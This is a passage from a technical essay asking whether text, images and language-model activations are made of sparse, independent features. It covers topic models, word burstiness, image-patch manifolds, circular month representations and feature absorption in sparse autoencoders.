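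With $L = 8$, the model's predictions were indistinguishable from those of dense assignment, even with hundreds of topics available. Training was also several times faster, taking about 200 seconds instead of more than 1,000 on Wikipedia with 800 topics. But with $L = 1$, training sometimes failed badly. Hughes and Sudderth suspect that one topic per word is too coarse for words with several senses.

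The limit of eight topics applies to each word, so an article could use eight topics for one word and eight others for the next. A second shortcut in the same method does reduce the number of topics per article, by permanently dropping any topic whose total share of the document has fallen close to zero. This did no visible harm to the predictions, so most topics are dispensable in most articles.

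### Does the prior create the sparsity?

The Dirichlet distribution is a prior, an assumption the modeller makes before seeing the text. Hughes and Sudderth set its total concentration across all topics to 0.5. With that setting, the formula above predicts about four topics in a 500-word article when 800 are available, before the model is fitted to any text. A low count from such a model could therefore result from the prior rather than the text.

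In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009) estimated the concentration from the texts, using a broad prior that allowed both sparse and even mixtures. One of their collections contained 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, averaging 102 words each. With 50 topics, the typical value of $a$ was 0.042 or 0.080, depending on how they modelled the topics' word distributions.

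These values correspond to about 8 and 12 topics in a 102-word abstract, while $a = 1$ would give about 34. So sparse mixtures fit the abstracts better than dense ones. But 8 to 12 topics is not a very small number for 100 words, and the model allowed only Dirichlet distributions, which can be sparse in only one way.

They also tried an asymmetric prior, in which each topic has its own concentration. It fitted better, raising the probability of each word in new patent abstracts by about 5% on average. The most heavily used topic had a concentration of 0.895 or 1.300 and consisted of words like "the", "of" and "and". The 30th most used topic had a concentration of 0.044 or 0.029. The best description of these texts therefore has one topic that nearly every abstract uses and many that most abstracts do not.

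### Words that come in bursts

Word repetition provides some evidence, without a topic model, that a text contains few topics. *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000) split Associated Press articles in half and checked whether words from the first half returned in the second. In the 1990 articles, "hostages" appeared in both halves of 638 articles, in only the first half of 505, in only the second half of 557, and in neither half of 76,787. If the halves were independent, about 17 articles would have had the word in both. When "hostages" was in the first half, it was also in the second 56% of the time, compared with 0.7% when it wasn't.

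Church's best-known example is Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama. The probability $p$ that a text mentioned him was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the probability of two in the same text would be about $p^2$, or 0.000036. The actual probability was about $0.75p$, or 0.0045, which is 125 times as high.

The chance of a second mention hardly depended on how common the word was. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally frequent in the 1990 articles, but when "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of an article, it appeared again in the second half 27% of the time, compared with only 5% for "except". Names and technical terms tended to return much more often than grammatical words and ordinary first names.

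Related words became more likely too. Church used the first half of each article as a search query and collected words from the most similar articles, leaving out any that the first half already contained. In articles from 1991, "peace" appeared in the second half 6.2% of the time when it was among these related words, compared with 0.9% when it was neither related nor already mentioned. A shared subject can explain this difference, but repetition can't, because the first half didn't contain "peace" in either case.

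A hidden cause, the article's subject, can reproduce the Noriega figures. Suppose that 0.8% of articles are about Panama, that each half of such an article mentions Noriega with probability 0.75, independently of the other half, and that no other articles mention him. Then a given half mentions Noriega with probability 0.008 × 0.75 = 0.006, and both halves mention him with probability 0.006 × 0.75 = 0.0045. Mentions in the two halves are strongly dependent across all articles, even though they are independent once the subject is known. So bursts rule out a model whose independent features are words, but they fit one whose features are subjects.

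This shows that subjects are rare and persist through an article, but it doesn't yet show that an article has only a few of them. If mentions fall at random within an article, a name needs to occur about 1.4 times per half on average to appear in a given half 75% of the time. If we assume, for illustration, that the name makes up one in 20 of the words its subject contributes, the subject needs about 55 words in the whole article. An article with 400 content words then has room for about seven such subjects. With many more, each would get too few words for its name to recur this often.

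Church found exceptions in articles that summarised the major stories of the day, week or year. The first half of these articles did not predict the second well, because the subject usually changed halfway through.

Topics don't explain all of the repetition either. *Accounting for Burstiness in Topic Models* (Doyle and Elkan, 2009) gives the example of a sports topic in which "rugby" and "hockey" are equally common overall. In latent Dirichlet allocation, seeing "rugby" makes the sports topic more probable, which raises the chances of both words. But a real document that has used "rugby" once is more likely to use it again than to use "hockey".

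One topic model gives each document its own version of every topic, so one document's sports topic can be mostly rugby and another's mostly hockey. It predicted new documents better than the standard model, and with a few topics it could fit as well as the standard model with many. Some of the standard model's topics may therefore exist only to account for repeated words.

### Sparse sums of discourse atoms

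Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used sparse coding in place of a topic model. They started from word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that represent the contexts in which each word occurs, and learned these from 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Sparse coding then rebuilt the vector $v_w$ of each word from a shared dictionary:

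$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero } \alpha_{w,j}.$$

The $A_j$ are the atoms and $\eta_w$ is the error. Arora and colleagues settled on $m \approx 2{,}000$ atoms and $k = 5$. They call the patterns "discourse atoms" because each tends to correspond to something people talk about. The words nearest to one atom include "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor", and those nearest to another include "membrane" and "mitochondria". The atoms assigned to "tie" included ones for clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, and mistakenly one for opera singers.

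Neither the limit of five atoms per word nor the size of the dictionary came from a theory. Allowing more than five atoms per word often added atoms that matched none of the word's senses. Running the algorithm several times from different random starting points and merging the near-duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. This stability is mild evidence that the atoms reflect something in the text, although about 100 of them seemed meaningless.

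The five-atom limit, which Arora and colleagues imposed, means that each word has few kinds of context. It doesn't describe how many topics a text contains. A word's vector also adds together its senses from across all of Wikipedia. If 60% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, the clothing sense gets a weight of about 0.6, even if each occurrence has only one sense. They tested this by merging 1,000 random pairs of words into artificial words with two meanings. For one standard type of word vector, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction.

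They claim that the subject at a typical place in a text combines about three or four atoms, which would be 0.2% of the dictionary. This suggests that few topics are present even within a short stretch of text. They mention the claim only in passing and leave its implications to later work.

The atoms also combine differently from topics. In the model behind the word vectors, a vector $c$ represents the current subject, and the probability of a word is proportional to $e^{c \cdot v_w}$. When $c$ is a sum of two atoms, their effects on word probabilities multiply, so a passage about music and money would favour words that suit both, such as "royalties". Latent Dirichlet allocation instead takes a weighted average of the topics' word probabilities, so the passage would mix music words with money words. Both models can have few subjects at once.

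Sparse autoencoders trained on document vectors would not be an independent check on topic models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives a common version of the autoencoders' training objective from a continuous model related to latent Dirichlet allocation. In that model, a document's vector is the sum of many small contributions, each from one topic. If both methods find few topics per text, the agreement may come from their shared assumptions.

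### Objects in photographs

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) had workers outline every object from 91 everyday categories in a large collection of photographs. The average photograph contained 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories, or about 4% of the 91 categories.

COCO's annotators worked from a fixed list of categories, which determines much of the result. The list contained countable things such as dogs and chairs, but not sky, grass or walls. In dense crowds, workers outlined only the first 10 to 15 people and marked the rest as a group. The choice of photographs also matters, because the researchers searched for many of them using pairs of categories, such as "dog + car", to find scenes with several kinds of object. Only 10% of the pictures in COCO contained just one of the listed categories, compared with more than 60% in two earlier collections.

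Counts of objects per scene are higher when the list of categories is longer. *Statistics of High-Level Scene Context* (Greene, 2013) reports 48,167 labelled objects in 3,499 scenes, or about 14 per scene. For *Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), a single expert labelled everything from buildings to cushions, using 2,693 categories. The average picture contained about 20 objects from about ten categories. That is about three times as many categories per picture as in COCO, but only 0.4% of the available categories, a tenth of the share in COCO.

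Category frequencies have a long tail. In COCO's 2017 training set of 118,287 photographs, more than half contain a person, but fewer than 200 contain a hair drier. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) relabelled COCO photographs with a much longer list of categories. In the current version, 337 of the 1,203 categories appear in at most ten of about 100,000 training photographs, and another 461 appear in 11 to 100. Two thirds of the categories are therefore labelled in no more than one photograph in 1,000.

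Those labels understate how common many objects are. Checking every photograph for all 1,203 categories would have taken too long, so the LVIS annotators checked for each category in only some of the photographs. A photograph without a "doorknob" label may still contain a doorknob. The long tail is probably real, since any particular unusual object appears in few photographs, but the exact frequencies depend partly on which photographs the annotators checked for each category.

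Objects in a scene are also far from independent. A stove makes a sink more likely and a palm tree less likely. Greene found that a classifier could identify the type of scene from a list of its objects about as accurately as people could from the picture. The type of scene is a hidden cause that many objects share, as a topic is for words.

### What counts as one feature?

The Hearst Foundation article has four topics under the model of Blei and colleagues. Its six sentences also name seven people and organisations and five sums of money, and describe several relations, such as who gives how much to whom. Every word also has grammatical properties, such as being a noun or a verb. A reader could count four features or several hundred.

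Topics have no natural size either. When Wallach and colleagues increased the number of topics from 25 to 100, 80% of the words in the largest of the original 25 topics ended up in seven topics under the asymmetric prior, but spread across many more under the symmetric prior. The fit to new abstracts was also better with 100 topics than with 25. *Word burstiness, topic models, and perplexity* reports, however, that Doyle and Elkan's model fitted one collection better with 40 topics than with 20 or 60. Other topic models tended to keep improving as the number grew.

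Dividing features more finely makes each one rarer, as with concepts and image atoms, but it can also increase the number in each text or scene. If "music" were split into separate features for every composer, orchestra and opera house, an article about a concert season might contain 30 of them instead of one. The 2,000 atoms that Arora and colleagues used were too coarse to separate all the senses in a dictionary, and a finer set could have changed their count of three or four atoms per place.

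The number of objects in a scene also depends on what counts as one object. A person in a photograph can be counted as one object, or as a face, two hands, a coat and six buttons. A picture contains few of the whole objects on a list of thousands, but that count doesn't measure how many parts, materials and spatial relations it contains.

Grammatical properties don't fit the pattern at any of these levels. English has far fewer of them than subjects or names, and a typical page contains a large share. Whatever it is about, a page has most of the common ones, such as plural nouns, past-tense verbs, prepositions and subordinate clauses, while a single word has only a few.

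## What about causes that vary continuously or are always present?

Most pages contain a past-tense verb, but a page can lack one. Other causes are always present. Every photograph has a camera position, a distance between the camera and the subject, and a direction and strength of light. Every text has a language and a level of formality, nearly every sentence has a tense, and every word has a position in the text.

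These causes fail the rarity condition because every sample has them. Calling one value zero doesn't change this. A camera that points north still has a direction, even if north counts as zero degrees.

A modeller can split a continuous or always-present cause into several on/off features. For example, every text has a language, but the feature "written in French" is rare in a mostly English collection. But if every sentence has one of three tenses, the three resulting features are present a third of the time on average, and they aren't independent because they exclude one another. A continuous cause is harder to handle because a modeller can split it as finely as they like.

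A description can still be sparse if it includes a few dense causes (ones that are always present). For example, if a photograph contains 20 of 10,000 rare features, and ten more numbers describe its light and camera, then only 30 of the 10,010 numbers are nonzero.

A bigger problem is that these causes don't add fixed patterns to the data. A surface's brightness is the strength of the light multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. Two surfaces that reflect 20% and 80% of the light have brightnesses of 20 and 80 in weak light, and 200 and 800 in light ten times as strong. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, but no similar transformation works for viewpoint, because turning the camera moves every edge in the picture.

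### One angle, many bumps

Suppose the only cause in some data is an angle, equally likely to take any value from 0 to 360 degrees, and each sample is the corresponding point on a circle. Two dense coordinates, the angle's cosine and sine, describe every sample exactly.

We can cover the circle with 36 bumps, each 10 degrees wide, and call a bump active when the angle falls inside it. Exactly one bump is active in every sample, so each is active 2.8% of the time. With 360 bumps of one degree each, that falls to 0.28%. This description looks very sparse, even though the cause is a single number that is always present.

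| Description of the angle | Share of samples in which each unit is active | Active at once | Kurtosis of one unit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 100% | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 36 bumps | 2.8% | 1 | 34 | 0.25% |
| 360 bumps | 0.28% | 1 | 358 | 0.0025% |

(The error is the average squared distance between the true point and the middle of its bump, as a share of the circle's squared radius. The kurtosis is for the units after subtracting their means.)

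The measured sparsity therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. So does kurtosis, which is half the Gaussian value for the cosine and more than a hundred times that value for a one-degree bump. Perrinet's edge dictionary tiled the orientations, sizes and positions of edges in this way. Tiling, like duplicate atoms, could explain why the share of active atoms fell when Fang and colleagues enlarged their dictionary.

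The bumps that tile a circle are not independent, since exactly one of the 36 is active in every sample. If each were active independently with probability 1/36, none would be active in 36% of samples, exactly one in 37%, and two or more in 26%. We can therefore distinguish a tiled angle from 36 separate causes by checking which features occur together, but not by counting rare features alone.

### The surface of edges

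Edges in photographs vary continuously in angle and position. In *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003) studied the shape this variation gives the data. They took 5,000 random patches of 3 by 3 pixels from each of 4,167 photographs and kept the 20% with the highest contrast, about 4.2 million patches.

They then took logarithms, subtracted each patch's mean and divided by its contrast, partly because illumination can vary widely while the surfaces in a scene stay the same. Each patch starts as nine numbers, and fixing its mean and contrast removes two degrees of freedom, so it becomes a point on a seven-dimensional sphere.

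An ideal edge has two parameters, its angle and its distance from the centre of the patch. A pixel that the edge crosses records an average of the bright and dark sides, so the patch changes smoothly as the edge turns or slides. Together, the ideal edges form a curved two-dimensional surface inside the sphere.

Half of the real patches lay within 26 degrees of this surface, in a region that fills only 9% of the sphere. The patches also became denser closer to the surface. A two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space leaves five perpendicular directions, so the number of uniformly random points at a small distance $\theta$ from it grows as $\theta^4$. The number of real patches grew only as $\theta^{1.4}$, so their density rose roughly as $\theta^{-2.5}$ towards the surface. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that the density becomes infinite at the surface.

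The surface is a problem for additive features because it curves. Averaging a patch whose edge is on the left with one whose edge is on the right gives a patch with two smaller steps, not one edge in the middle. A dictionary can still represent the surface by storing many separate edges. To measure distances accurately, Lee and colleagues covered the surface with 14,376 small triangles. A dictionary with one atom per triangle would use each atom for about 0.007% of edges on average, even though the edges have only two continuous causes.

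These results cover only high-contrast patches, and half of those lie outside the 9%. They also depend on the instrument. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on range images, which use a laser to record each point's distance instead of its brightness. Those patches clustered around the 510 patterns that use only two values, and neighbourhoods that filled 0.14% of the sphere contained 80% of the patches.

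Lee and colleagues say the difference arises because a camera averages the detail within a pixel, whereas the laser scanner usually returns the nearest distance. According to *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026), later work found that range patches of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels do lie along continuous circular shapes, much like those from cameras. So whether an edge looks like a continuous cause or a set of discrete ones can depend on the sensor and the size of the patch.

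### A Klein bottle of edges and bars

*On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues, 2007) extended the surface to include bars as well as edges. It concluded that the most common high-contrast patches of 3 by 3 pixels lie near a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface that needs at least four dimensions to avoid passing through itself.

Carlsson (2009), in *Topology and Data*, builds it from a brightness profile and a direction:

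$$f(x,y) = q(\lambda x + \mu y), \qquad q(t) = c_0 + c_1 t + c_2 t^2, \qquad \lambda^2 + \mu^2 = 1.$$

The pair $(\lambda, \mu)$ gives the direction in which brightness changes, and the profile $q$ describes how it changes along that direction. The linear term $c_1 t$ produces a gradual edge and the quadratic term $c_2 t^2$ produces a bar. With the mean and contrast of $q$ fixed, the possible profiles form a loop that runs from a rising edge to a bright bar, a falling edge, a dark bar and back to the rising edge.

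A loop of profiles and a loop of directions together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Each patch appears twice on this torus, because turning the direction by 180 degrees and reversing the profile leaves the patch unchanged. Joining the duplicates turns the torus into a Klein bottle.

The evidence for the complete surface is weaker than the evidence for its densest parts. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes three shapes at successive levels of resolution: a circle, three circles and a Klein bottle. Carlsson reports that lowering the density threshold to include less common patches did not reveal the Klein bottle, because diagonal bars were too rare.

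The researchers therefore picked 30 points at random from the thinly populated part of the theoretical surface and added the real patches nearest to each. The enlarged data set had one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed void. A torus has the same counts, but a further test ruled it out. Although the added patches were real, the researchers used the theory to choose them.

*Move Schedules* (2021) reports that about 60% of the high-contrast patches lie close to a model of the Klein bottle, in a region that makes up about 21% of the sphere's volume. That is about three times as many patches as expected by chance, so the surface is a useful but incomplete summary of these patches.

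### Few directions at each place

A model can express the idea that a small part of a photograph is simple without using a dictionary. *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images* (Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues, 2014) treats the responses of several filters in each small neighbourhood as Gaussian, with correlations that vary smoothly across the picture. This generalizes the Gaussian scale mixture, in which only the overall strength varies.

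Suppose one filter measures how brightness changes horizontally and another measures how it changes vertically. Along a contour whose brightness changes at 30 degrees to the horizontal, their responses are in the ratio cos 30° to sin 30°, or 0.87 to 0.5, so the responses fall on a line when plotted against each other. Where the contour has bent and the angle is 60 degrees, the ratio is reversed and the points fall on a different line. Both filters respond in both places, so neither response is sparse, but once the angle is known, one number is enough to describe both responses at each place.

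Hénaff and colleagues found strong local correlations of this kind at many places in a photograph. The correlations were usually weaker in noise with the same strength at each spatial frequency. They also weakened when the researchers scrambled the phases of the filters.

Hénaff and colleagues then learned filters whose responses in each neighbourhood stayed close to a few directions and could be used to reconstruct the photograph. Most of the filters were oriented, though the method did not require individual responses to be sparse. This is another way to get edge-like filters without assuming that images are made of separate edges.

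They also generated new images from the local correlations alone, and these were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Removing the weakest directions at each place preserved the oriented structure, and strengthening them added artificial texture. Photographs therefore have few active directions at each place, as in the sparse-feature model, except that the directions can turn continuously from place to place.

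### Months and years in text

Text consists of discrete words, but some of its causes are continuous. Part of the evidence comes from language models, whose internal vectors arrange certain concepts along curves. Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months, and Gurnee and colleagues found a curve that a model uses to determine where to break a line, which requires keeping count.

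Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such shapes to the text itself. They used word embeddings (word vectors) computed from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The method starts from a table with one entry for each pair of words,

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. The embeddings come from the table's main eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that the table only rescales when it multiplies them.

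For pairs of months, the entry depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have about the same entry as June and August. If $C(d)$ is the entry for months $d$ apart, multiplying the table by a cosine wave gives

$$\sum_j C(m-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda \cos\frac{2\pi m}{12}, \qquad \lambda = \sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}.$$

The result is the original wave multiplied by $\lambda$, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same steps work for a sine wave. If these two waves have the largest $\lambda$, plotting each month by its two main coordinates places the months around a circle in calendar order. Faster waves add smaller ripples. If the entries shrink by a factor of $e$ over six months, Karkada and colleagues' formula makes the second wave about half as large as the first.

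Years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve. A straight line would not fit because of the shape of $C$. Suppose the similarity of two years is $e^{-\Delta/50}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of years between them. The squared distance between their vectors is $2(1 - e^{-\Delta/50})$, which is 0.36 for years a decade apart and 0.66 for years two decades apart. On a straight line, doubling the gap would quadruple the squared distance to 1.45. The curve has to keep turning into new dimensions, so a method that counts directions can count a single continuous cause as many features.

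Karkada and colleagues next deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the table for English Wikipedia. They left out May, which is ambiguous. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The months' co-occurrences with other words provided enough information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August".

Their explanation is a hidden time of year $t$ that changes the probability of many words at once:

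$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of year when word $i$ is most common, and $g$ is largest when $t = t_i$. If words are independent once $t$ is known, averaging over the year makes the association between two words depend only on the gap between their peaks. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

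This is good evidence for a continuous cause in the data, because it comes from word counts and not just from a neural network. It also shows that one cause has graded effects on many words, which a list of twelve separate month features would not capture.

### Is a circle always continuous?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the circle of weekdays in three language models behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous range. A circular arrangement of vectors therefore doesn't by itself show that the cause is continuous.

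They fitted a smooth ring through the seven average vectors and moved the model's internal vector around it in equal steps. In an early layer, the model's behaviour barely changed near each weekday's average but changed quickly between neighbouring days. In a layer close to the output, it changed more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work found a continuous response.

The gaps between weekdays on the circle don't seem to represent time of day, which was an obvious candidate because Monday evening is closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tried 22 clock times in sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}." and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, changing the time caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts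 about as large as those from clock times.

Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction associated with early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model did represent time of day, but not in the gaps between weekdays.

Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector mostly moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days. In ordinary web text, the vectors formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding words caused in the vectors for all seven days.

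Weekdays are discrete, so this result may not apply to colour or the time of year, and Gupta and colleagues left such concepts for later work. Still, the result means researchers need to find samples between the named points before they call a curve continuous. The seasonal words pass a version of this test because their peaks don't have to coincide with the months.

### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

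If a curve really is continuous, a sparse autoencoder can divide it into short segments, as with the angle at the start of this section. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. As the number of units rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoders divided the circle into finer arcs, and the total loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) kept falling slightly.

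This matters when there are other features to find. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is present, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss on it when the autoencoder gives it $n_i$ units. Under simplifying assumptions, training has to choose the $n_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

An on/off feature needs one unit and gains nothing from a second. If all features are like this, $N$ units represent the $N$ most common features. But if a feature varies along a curve, the loss on it may keep falling as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is its number of units. Another unit on a common curve can then reduce the total loss more than the first unit on a rare feature.

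Suppose every feature is such a curve and their frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, one more unit must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, so $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature that has units. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

When $\beta < \alpha$, the exponent is below −1 and the most common curves take up a fixed share of the units, however many units there are. The number of features found then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, using ten times as many units increases the number of features found by a factor of only 5.4.

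A single curve can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve whose loss fell slowly, and all the others were on/off. An autoencoder with 100 million units found only 3 million features, so counting its units as features would overestimate how many it found by a factor of more than 30.

The problem may be much smaller in practice, because real features probably vary in strength as well as in their position on the curve. When Michaud and colleagues added such variation, tiling stopped and the loss levelled off at about two units per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. A circle then needs about four units. If all angles are equally likely, each unit is active half the time the circle is present, whereas each of 36 bumps would be active 2.8% of the time. The same cause can therefore look dense or sparse depending on which solution training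 finds.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in autoencoders trained on a real language model. If units tile a curve, neighbouring ones should point in nearly the same direction, but they found no large share of units with such close neighbours. An autoencoder for an image model had a meaningful share, but those units may have been duplicates. They left open whether real autoencoders waste many units on curves.

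### Rare features with several dimensions

Defenders of the sparse picture can accept all these curves and still keep most of the model. A curve may itself be a feature that is absent from most samples. The angle of an edge matters only where there is an edge, and a passage about matrix algebra usually has no month. Michaud and colleagues assume data of this kind:

$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i, \qquad \Pr(f_i \neq 0) \ll 1.$$

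In the original model, each feature had a fixed pattern and a single strength. Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a month on its circle, and $S_i$ contains the patterns those numbers multiply. The only assumption this drops is that each feature has just one direction. Features can still be rare, independent and additive, with few active at once.

This is a reasonable fix for months, edges and a dog's pose, but it doesn't work for lighting, viewpoint, language or register, which are always present.

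Combining rare features into one feature with several dimensions also makes the claim of sparsity harder to test, because the result depends on which features are grouped. A modeller can merge the 36 bumps back into a dense angle, but could also merge every topic into one "subject" that nearly all texts have. A partial remedy is to check how often all the members of a group are absent at once. At least one bump is active in every sample of the circle, so the angle is dense. Many passages mention no month and have no obvious season, so a feature that combines the months can still be sparse.

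### Dense values that change sparsely

Another defence is based on change over time. A car in a video always has a position and an apparent size, so neither is rare, but both may hardly change from one frame to the next. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured how objects' horizontal position, vertical position and area changed between frames. They used object outlines from two collections of real video, one from YouTube and one recorded from cars, with more than 300,000 transitions in total.

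Most changes were small and a few were large. The best-fitting generalized Laplacian had a shape parameter of about 0.5, at the heavy-tailed end of the range that Simoncelli found for wavelet coefficients.

In the model of Klindt and colleagues, each factor has a Gaussian value at any one moment, and only its changes are sparse:

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,|z_t - z_{t-1}|^{\alpha}\big), \qquad \alpha < 2.$$

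Here $z_t$ is the factor's value in frame $t$, $\lambda$ controls the typical size of a change, and $\alpha$ is the shape parameter. The two halves of the model are compatible because a sum of many sparse changes can be close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

Klindt and colleagues proved that when factors change sparsely, pairs of successive images determine them up to their order and signs, provided that the factors are independent, the model is correct and different factor values always produce different images. For example, suppose objects usually move either sideways or up and down. Diagonal axes would describe any single frame as well as horizontal and vertical ones, but both diagonal coordinates would change in most movements. Gaussian changes would not favour either pair of axes.

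The measurements support a weaker claim than the theorem requires. As with filter responses, heavy tails don't show that any change is exactly zero, and a mixture of still and fast-moving scenes could produce them. The factors also depended on one another, since motion typically changes an object's position and apparent size together. A moving camera changes both for everything in view at once.

This defence also changes the claim, because it doesn't apply to a single photograph. It could extend to some of the dense causes in text, though Klindt and colleagues studied only video. A book written in French usually stays in French, and its register may stay the same for chapters. But position in the text changes with every word, and the viewpoint changes in every frame of a steady camera pan.

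## What happens when one feature implies another?

Nested categories fail the independence condition. Every dog is an animal, so a sample with the feature "dog" must also have the feature "animal". Suppose that animals appear in 10% of samples and dogs in 2%. If the two features were independent, 0.2% of samples would have both. In fact 2% do, and the correlation between the features is 0.43. Word bursts in news articles are correlated features too, but there one word only makes another more likely, without guaranteeing it.

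Nested features can still be sparse, with only a few active for any one object. Suppose a taxonomy has ten top-level categories, and each category splits into ten subcategories, down to a fifth level. It contains 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 categories, but each object belongs to only five of them, one per level. A sixth level would add a million categories but only one more active feature per object. The broadest categories are fairly common, but nearly all the others are rare.

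### The cheapest description of a dog

Let $f_1$ be the pattern that any animal adds to the data and $f_2$ the extra pattern that a dog adds. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. A sample with a dog is then $f_1 + f_2$, and a sample with some other animal is $f_1$.

The natural dictionary has one atom for each pattern, and an average of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 atoms are active per sample. An alternative dictionary has the atoms $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, with only the second active when there is a dog. The first atom is then active in 8% of samples and the second in 2%, for an average of 0.10. Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample exactly, so a penalty on the number of active atoms favours the alternative, in which the "animal" atom means "animal other than a dog".

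Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a more general version. They considered codes in which a share $\delta$ of the animal pattern has moved into the dog atom, so that the animal atom's coefficient on dogs falls to $1 - \delta$. The average sum of coefficients is

$$p_{\text{dog}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}},$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ is the probability of a dog and $p_{\text{other}}$ that of any other animal. With the numbers above, it falls steadily from 0.12 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.10 at $\delta = 1$, so training has a reason to go all the way.

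In the proof, the dog atom can grow longer as it includes more of the animal pattern. Many methods instead fix the length of every atom at one. Under that constraint, the dog atom needs a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, and the average penalty is 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.41 = 0.108, still below 0.12.

If several members of a family are present together, a sparsity penalty can instead erase the specific features. Suppose a sample contains $k$ kinds of fruit, and each is a shared fruit pattern plus a detail of its own with length $\alpha$. Separate atoms for the fruits cost $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active atom. A single "fruit" atom costs only $\lambda$, but it leaves out the details, which adds a squared error of $k\alpha^2$ if they are perpendicular. The two costs are equal when

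$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) derived this threshold, which predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 of the paper's artificial settings. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.28 for ten. If apple is the only fruit, there is no finite threshold, so it always keeps its own atom.

### Feature absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues use the term "feature absorption" for cases where a general feature's unit fails to activate when a more specific feature that implies it is present. They first produced it in a small simulation with four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's unit did not activate on samples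 containing that rarer feature.

Correlation short of strict implication can also distort a sparse code, though less severely. In a variant where the rarer feature appeared with the common one 95% of the time, the common feature's unit still responded when both were present, but at about two thirds of its usual strength.

"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in a real language model using spelling, which provides nested features with a known right answer. The word "short" implies "starts with S", just as "dog" implies "animal". The researchers studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to detect from the model's activations whether a word starts with that letter, then looked for the autoencoder unit that best matched the probe.

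One unit seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of S-words it found, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". A unit for variants of that word activated instead. That unit's pattern was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's S direction, but the unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

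Switching off the "short" unit sharply reduced the model's preference for answering S. When the researchers removed the S direction from the unit's pattern and switched the unit off again, the effect was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the model was using the S direction absorbed into the "short" unit, and that the missing activity wasn't just a labelling mistake.

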